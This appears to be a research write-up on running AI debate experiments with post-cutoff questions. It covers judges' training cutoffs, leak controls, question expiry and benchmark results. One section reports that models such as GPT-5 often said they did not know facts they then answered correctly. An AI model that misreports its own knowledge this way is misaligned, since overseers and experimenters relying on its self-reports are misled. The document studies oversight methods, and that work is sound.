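Most failures on requests about deaths happened because the model did not search. All the models had the same search tool and instructions to search before answering questions that might depend on recent events. Even with long reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 made no search on 23% of the indirect requests about deaths. It answered 60% correctly overall, and 78% when it searched at least twice. GPT-5.4 searched far more and answered 94.5% correctly.

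The researchers chose difficult requests. They kept a request for a given model only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts without search. The gaps therefore do not show how often models overlook changes in ordinary use.

A debate question usually names the event, as the direct questions did, so a judge with a search tool would probably find the answer. But the judge might not check an assumption behind an argument. If a debater cites a promise by the mayor of Paris, the judge may not look up whether that mayor is still in office. Some verdicts would then rest on current facts and others on outdated ones, and the judge's average accuracy would not show which verdicts were which.

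### Controls for a judging experiment

The simplest control is to give the judge no tools and no memory of earlier sessions. The experimenter should also write the judge's full instructions, or at least have a copy, because a chat service may add the current date or recent news to them.

The debaters should work from a fixed set of documents. If they are arguing about a future event, the experimenter should collect the documents before the outcome, as Tao and colleagues did every two days. If they are arguing about a past event, later documents are acceptable, but every session should use the same set. In both cases, the time of collection is more reliable than the date on the page. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used news articles with stated dates from 1995 to 2029, but selected them according to when a program had copied them from the web. None of the 10,000 articles it checked violated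 the cutoff.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) shows the benefit of saved pages over a date filter. A model forecasting 150 Polymarket questions from saved pages scored about the same as the market price. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052, probably because it had read later facts. Even with saved pages, 3 of 300 searches for research papers returned content that was too new or that the researchers could not date.

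A frozen set can also leave out the decisive document. Tao and colleagues found that four in five of the web addresses they collected appeared in only one of the four services' results, so using several reduces the risk that one debater has nothing to quote. Tao and colleagues also hid pages that showed the market price, since a model could copy the price instead of weighing the evidence.

The experimenter should keep a full record of what each model received and wrote, and check the debaters' factual claims against the documents. A claim that isn't in the documents may be invented or remembered from training. If the experiment allows only the documents as evidence, such a claim is a reason to exclude the session or analyse it separately.

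Finally, the experimenter should run the no-context test with the same background and rules as the debate, because these can also give away the answer. Training a small, older model on similar questions, as *Pitfalls* did, can help identify the effect of wording. Neither test can detect a leak during the debate, such as a debater's remark that it has to defend the wrong answer, so the experimenter also has to read the transcripts.

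## Newer models: where a judge's knowledge ends and how fast questions expire

Controls against leaks protect a post-cutoff question only while the judge's training data ends before the event. Developers keep training new models on newer text, so the question eventually stops being a knowledge gap for new judges. The timing depends on where each model's knowledge ends, which the stated cutoff indicates only roughly.

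### Why knowledge fades instead of stopping

In tests, a model's accuracy on questions about events usually falls over several months rather than all at once at its stated cutoff. *FinCutBench* asks 200 four-option questions about each month and fits three phases to a model's accuracy: a high level, a steady decline and a low level. GPT-5.6 Sol's decline began after November 2025 and ended in June 2026. Qwen3.8-27B's lasted only from December 2025 to March 2026.

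One reason for the slope is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A model whose training data ends a month after an election has the first reports but not the later analyses, books and encyclopedia entries. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, quizzed Claude and GPT models on dated events from Wikipedia and attributes the smooth curves partly to this thin coverage and partly to models guessing near-future events better than later ones. Some of the slope therefore comes from models inferring trends, which they can still do for events after the training data ends.

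Developers also typically train a model in stages, first on a huge general collection of text, then on a smaller and better selection, and finally on examples that teach it to act as an assistant. Later stages can add newer facts. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-6 Astra is 30 April 2026, but according to *FinCutBench*, the company says it collected some of the training data as late as 6 August 2026.

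A model's name is a poor guide to its knowledge. Several releases can share the same first stage of training, and Shankar suspects that this is true of Claude Opus 4.7 and the Claude models that followed it up to August 2026. A developer can also update the model behind an existing name. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) left one model out of *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* because they could not verify which version they were receiving. An experimenter should record the dates of the tests and use a dated version where the developer offers one, such as the Claude Haiku 4.5 version with 1 October 2025 in its name.

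### Stated and measured cutoffs

Even a stated cutoff can have more than one meaning. Anthropic publishes both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for each model and the date on which its training data ends. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are February and July 2025. The comparison table on the *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives only February, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only July. Someone who relied on the first page could assume that the model wasn't trained on events from the five months after February, although its training data covers them. Google states a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects ends in January 2025.

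Researchers can measure a model's cutoff in several ways by testing the model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source actually reflects. They collected successive versions of the same documents and measured the model's perplexity, a statistic for how unexpected a text is to the model, on each version. Perplexity starts to rise when the versions are newer than what the model learned.

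*Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's page about this work, reports that effective cutoffs were often much older than the stated ones. A recent copy of the web still contains many outdated pages, and software that removes near-duplicates can affect which version of a document remains. Cheng and colleagues could check these explanations on the institute's model Olmo because its training data is public.

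*LLMLagBench* uses questions instead, so it also works when only a model's answers are available. Its 1,713 questions cover news from 2021 to 2025, at about seven a week. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches for one or more dates when the average score drops abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. For almost two years before its stated cutoff, the model had only partial knowledge of the news.

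Qian and colleagues built a test called FinDendro from US financial facts. It places the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance accuracy and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. The table compares the results of both tests with the stated cutoffs.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured by *LLMLagBench* | Measured by Qian and colleagues |
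|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | not tested | July–September 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | January–March 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | April–June 2021 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March and June 2024 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | not tested |

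The two tests' estimates of when Llama's knowledge ends differ by more than two years. One test used questions about widely reported news. The other used mostly questions about exact figures, such as a share price at the end of a month, which a model may retain for a much shorter period. *FinCutBench* found a similar difference within Claude Haiku 5.5, which reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements but not until around August on economics and policy. That is two months after the stated end of its training data, so the model may have inferred some of those answers. No single date covers every subject, so an experimenter should measure the cutoff with questions like those in the debate.

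The wording of the test also matters. LLMLagBench instructed models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they lacked the answer. After its last drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, so the test may have found when the model stops answering rather than when its knowledge ends. This explanation does not fit gpt-oss-120b, which declined only 32% of the later questions and answered most of the rest wrongly. The uncertainty about Gemini affects Guo and colleagues' experiment, where it was the second judge. If its knowledge ended in June 2024, it lacked knowledge of many more of the true claims than its stated cutoff implies.

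Some cutoff dates disagree because they mark different points on the decline in a model's accuracy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gives 16 February 2026, Shankar estimates late February, and *FinCutBench* reports June. Shankar uses the midpoint of the decline, while *FinCutBench* uses the end. The decline in *FinCutBench* runs from November to June, so its midpoint is also around the end of February. An experimenter who needs an ignorant judge should use the end of the decline, and should still run a no-context test because accuracy can remain above chance after the decline.

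Claude Opus 5's results are harder to explain. Its stated cutoff is May 2026, but its answers to Shankar's quizzes seemed to show no more knowledge than those of Claude models with a stated cutoff of January 2026. The same was true when Shankar asked about software package versions.

### Facts that GPT-5 said it did not know

FinDendro shows that a model's report of what it knows can be far from what it can answer. Guo and colleagues relied on such reports when they dropped 12 of their 20 candidate events. Asking a judge what it knows is easier than measuring its cutoff, which takes hundreds of questions.

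The dataset contains 2,226 dated facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. One question is about US inflation in June 2023, with 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8% as the options. In a separate session, each value appears twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as the best guess of a model that does not know. The model's choice then shows both its answer and whether it claims to know it.

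Many of these facts are easy to infer because economic figures often barely change from month to month. A model that repeated the previous month's value would get 47% of the numerical questions right, so Qian and colleagues excluded those questions when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of the months. For questions about its rate decisions, they averaged the accuracy for increases, cuts and unchanged rates, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores only 33%. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

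GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. On the controlled facts alone, the published figures imply that it claimed to know about 45%, still far below its accuracy. The next table shows the accuracy of the four largest models, separated by what each model claimed.

| Model | All controlled facts | Facts it claimed to know | Facts it said it did not know |
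|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 58 | 29 |

For example, GPT-5 reported that it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, but its best guess of $55.51 was exactly right. Its reports of what it knew were least accurate for share prices, where it claimed to know only 5% of the answers but got 59% right. On the Federal Reserve's decisions, claims and accuracy were much closer in all four models.

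If an experimenter kept only the controlled facts that GPT-5 said it did not know, about 741 would remain. Around 510 of these date from before its measured cutoff, and GPT-5 answered 75% of them correctly, compared with 33% of the 231 later ones. If 33% is its accuracy when it does not know the answer, it must have known about 63% of the 510. In a two-option debate, it would pick the right side on about 81% of the 510 before reading any argument (0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5).

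FinDendro's questions offered options, so a model might recognise a figure it could not have produced unaided. This makes FinDendro more relevant to debate, where the judge also sees the possible answers. Guo and colleagues asked the judge open questions about events, which can miss knowledge that the judge could use once it saw the options.

GPT-4o and Llama were much closer to guessing on the facts they said they did not know. Guo and colleagues' main judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, so their screening may have worked better than the same screening would with GPT-5. The problem also appears in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which *FinCutBench* tested on 1,800 questions from January to September 2026. The model answered "IDK" ("I don't know") 96.4% of the time when it was allowed to, yet it was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose one of the four options. Without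 the few questions it answered when "IDK" was allowed, it could still score about 52%, twice the score from guessing.

These are financial questions, but *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a related problem with names. Models had to choose which of two names they recognised better. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the other models recognised a name, but at about zero with its own record on names it demonstrably knew. A screen of this kind may mainly remove famous topics. Many of the events that Guo and colleagues dropped were long-running and heavily reported, which fits this explanation, though the model may also have known a lot about them.

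Models' claims to know something were more reliable than their denials. In the test with names, models almost never preferred an invented name to one they knew, and GPT-5 was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know. Small models can be unreliable in both their claims and their denials. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the FinDendro facts but got only 38% of those right. Llama 3.3 claimed to know about events up to early 2023, almost two years after its measured knowledge ended.

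If a strong judge claims to know the answer, that is therefore a good reason to suspect a question, but a denial is not evidence that the question is safe to use. To check what the judge knows, the experimenter has to make it choose between the same options it will see in the debate. Telling the judge to answer as of an earlier date does not help. In FinDendro, that instruction reduced GPT-5's claims of knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

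### How quickly 1,802 questions expire

The 1,802 newer news questions in FutureBench show how fast a question set can shrink as training cutoffs move later. Of these, 900 concern events from the 13 months from November 2024 through November 2025, and 902 concern events from the five months from December 2025 through April 2026. The calculation below assumes an even spread within each period.

For a judge with a cutoff at the end of January 2025, ten of the first 13 months are still new:

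(10 ÷ 13 × 900 + 902) ÷ 1,802 ≈ 88%

For a judge with a cutoff at the end of January 2026, only February, March and April are new:

(3 ÷ 5 × 902) ÷ 1,802 ≈ 30%

A judge with a May 2026 cutoff has no new questions left. The table applies the calculation to released models. The Claude Fable dates come from Anthropic's pages for *Claude Fable 5* and Claude Fable 5.1, and the Astra cutoff comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *LLMLagBench* and *FinCutBench* collected the remaining dates from the developers. The delay runs from the end of the stated month, or from the exact day if the developer gives one.

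| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Delay (months) | Questions still new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 4 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 5 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 | 0% |
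| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 3 | 0% |

In the second half of 2026, the delay between cutoff and release was two to five months, so a new judge lacks knowledge of only a few months of events at release. The next model's training data can soon cover those events. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 12 weeks after Fable 5, but its stated cutoff is five months later than Fable 5's. A question written in June 2026 about a March event was suitable for Fable 5 but had expired for the newest Fable model by September.

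A new model does not always have a later training cutoff. In October, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current Claude models. A later version of the page, which includes Fable 5.2, lists the same month. Sweden's September election and the October 3SUM result therefore came after the stated cutoffs of all these models, though Anthropic had the 3SUM proof before its publication.

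The percentages assume that each model's knowledge stops abruptly at its cutoff, but GPT-5.6 Sol's measured knowledge of finance fades steadily from November to June. With a sharp cutoff on 16 February, about 440 of the 1,802 questions would be new to Sol. If its knowledge of news faded at the same rate as its knowledge of finance, the equivalent of about 390 questions would be new, spread across all five months from December to April. On questions dated after 16 February, Sol would still have about 40% of the advantage it has on older events. Sorting by the stated cutoff would therefore put many partly known questions in the "new" group.

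Opus 5's stated cutoff of May 2026 leaves no questions, but Shankar estimates that its knowledge ends around late December 2025, which would leave about 720 (4 ÷ 5 × 902). Only a no-context test would show whether those questions are usable.

A comparison of several judges can use only questions dated after the latest cutoff among them. A comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 and Fable 5 could use the 30% of questions dated after January 2026, but adding Fable 5.1 would leave none.

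### Renewing the questions

The most direct response is to keep writing new questions. *FinCutBench* adds 200 each month and prepares them in the middle or later part of the following month. A program writes 130 from economic and market data, and a language model writes the other 70 from research reports. Another model session then checks those 70 against the reports.

The human work needed to renew questions depends on the subject and the method. For LLMLagBench, a model wrote 8,415 candidate questions from news articles in 2025, and the researchers kept 1,713 after checking them by hand. They rejected one that asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday is always on 5 May. FinCutBench used a newer model and automated checks before any human review, and at least two of its three experts approved each of the 126 questions in their sample. The two rates are not directly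 comparable, because LLMLagBench's is for raw drafts and FinCutBench's is for finished questions, but renewal probably needs less human work than it did.

When new questions arrive at a steady rate, that rate also limits how much an experimenter can learn on the day a judge is released. At LLMLagBench's rate of seven questions a week, a judge released four months after its cutoff would have about 120 usable questions. If the judge were guessing between two options, its score would vary by about nine percentage points either way. At FutureBench's rate over its latest five months, about 180 questions a month, there would be about 720 questions, and the score would vary by less than four points either way.

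New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in a judge's score could come from the questions. To check this, FinCutBench gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, all released before any of the months compared. From the first four months of the test period to the last four, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 points, while the older models' average fell by four. The older models were close to guessing throughout, so their scores can show whether the questions became easier to guess but not whether the events became more obscure.

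In a debate experiment, the same check would mean running one unchanged judge on both the old and new questions. If its no-context accuracy and gain from debate are the same on both sets, the experimenter has some reason to compare a newer judge's results with the earlier ones.

### Keeping an old judge

The alternative is to keep using the same judge. A question that postdates a fixed model's training stays outside that training permanently. The 1,802 FutureBench questions remain post-cutoff for GPT-5.1 in 2026 and would remain so in 2030. Results with GPT-5.1 also stay valid for that model. Expiry only prevents someone from repeating the experiment with a newer judge and the same questions.

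A fixed judge also has a supply of questions that grows every month. Keeping the same judge makes changes in the debaters easier to see, because a difference between this year's results and next year's cannot come from a new judge. The drawback is that the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows, so an experiment that began with only an information gap gradually tests both. If accuracy falls, the judge may have failed to follow better arguments. Letting the old judge read the documents itself shows whether it can still understand the material, but not whether it can follow a much stronger debater.

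Access is a practical problem for models that only the developer can run. On its page for Fable 5, Anthropic already labels the model as legacy and promises to keep it only until 9 June 2027. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 8 September 2027 as the earliest date Amazon's cloud service may withdraw that model. Both dates are exactly a year after the model became available on the service. An experimenter who chose Astra in December 2026 would have nine months of guaranteed access through Amazon, which is too short for a study that adds questions every year.

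A model's input can change even while the model stays the same. Shankar found that OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use to reach its models, adds the current date to every request to recent models. The date doesn't reveal any events, but it shows how much time has passed since the judge was trained, so the judge may rely less on its older knowledge.

Anyone with a copy of a model's public weights and suitable hardware can keep running the same model, so withdrawal isn't a problem. Choosing an open model is also less of a sacrifice than it used to be, given recent releases. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, reached the low level in FinCutBench in March 2026, with a likely range of February to June. Questions about events from July 2026 onwards should therefore suit it indefinitely, subject to a no-context test.

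Open models are the easiest to preserve, but they can have the least informative documentation. The FinCutBench researchers found no stated cutoff for any of the four Qwen models in their main test. For DeepSeek V4.1, they found only dates for parts of the training data. An experimenter who freezes such a model has to measure its cutoff.

### Models trained only on older text

A judge trained only on text from before a chosen date would have a known cutoff and would be truly ignorant of later events. Experimenters could also reuse years of old questions that have expired for ordinary models. The DatedGPT models are one attempt at this. Qian and colleagues tested the 2014 version, along with ten models from two similar families, TiMaGPT and ChronoGPT.

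None of these models was usable as a judge. They were so small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, that they often chose the first option whatever the question was, so Qian and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to each answer. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after the training cutoffs, and guessing would have scored 27%. The models did not know the later facts and showed almost no knowledge of the earlier ones.

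A debate judge needs the background knowledge and reading ability that these models lack. A much larger date-limited model might have both, but a developer would have to spend most of what it costs to train a leading model and leave out recent text. The developer would also have to check the dates of the remaining text, since an old web page can contain later additions.

### What publication does to a question set

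New models will learn about major news from ordinary reporting, even if no one publishes questions about it. Publishing the questions and answers can help them learn it sooner and more completely. A model might never have learned a minor detail that appeared in one local newspaper, but a public dataset states that detail next to the exact question the judge will be asked. A model trained on that dataset could recognise the right option without having learned anything else about the event.

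Publishing planted falsehoods adds another risk. FutureBench pairs its questions with invented news reports, and a model trained on those reports without their labels could start the debate already believing the false answer.

Publishing the answers does not close the knowledge gap for a judge whose weights are already fixed, as long as it has no search tool. But the debaters will usually be newer models and may have learned the published answers in training.

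Experimenters can reduce these risks by publishing the method, the dates and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions private until a study ends. The sample questions printed in the LLMLagBench paper, for instance, are not part of its final set. However, other researchers cannot check a private answer key, so outside reviewers need access to it.

Expired questions can still be useful for comparing models. In FutureBench, models adopted fewer false answers about older events than about newer ones, but the two groups of questions also differed in topic and difficulty. Testing an older and a newer model on the same questions removes that confound. For example, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could judge the same debates about events from February to April 2026, which fall after Fable 5's stated cutoff and before Fable 5.1's. The two models also differ in ability, so the experiment would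 need a control set of events after both cutoffs. If Fable 5.1 did better only on the events from February to April, the likely reason would be that it already knew what had happened.
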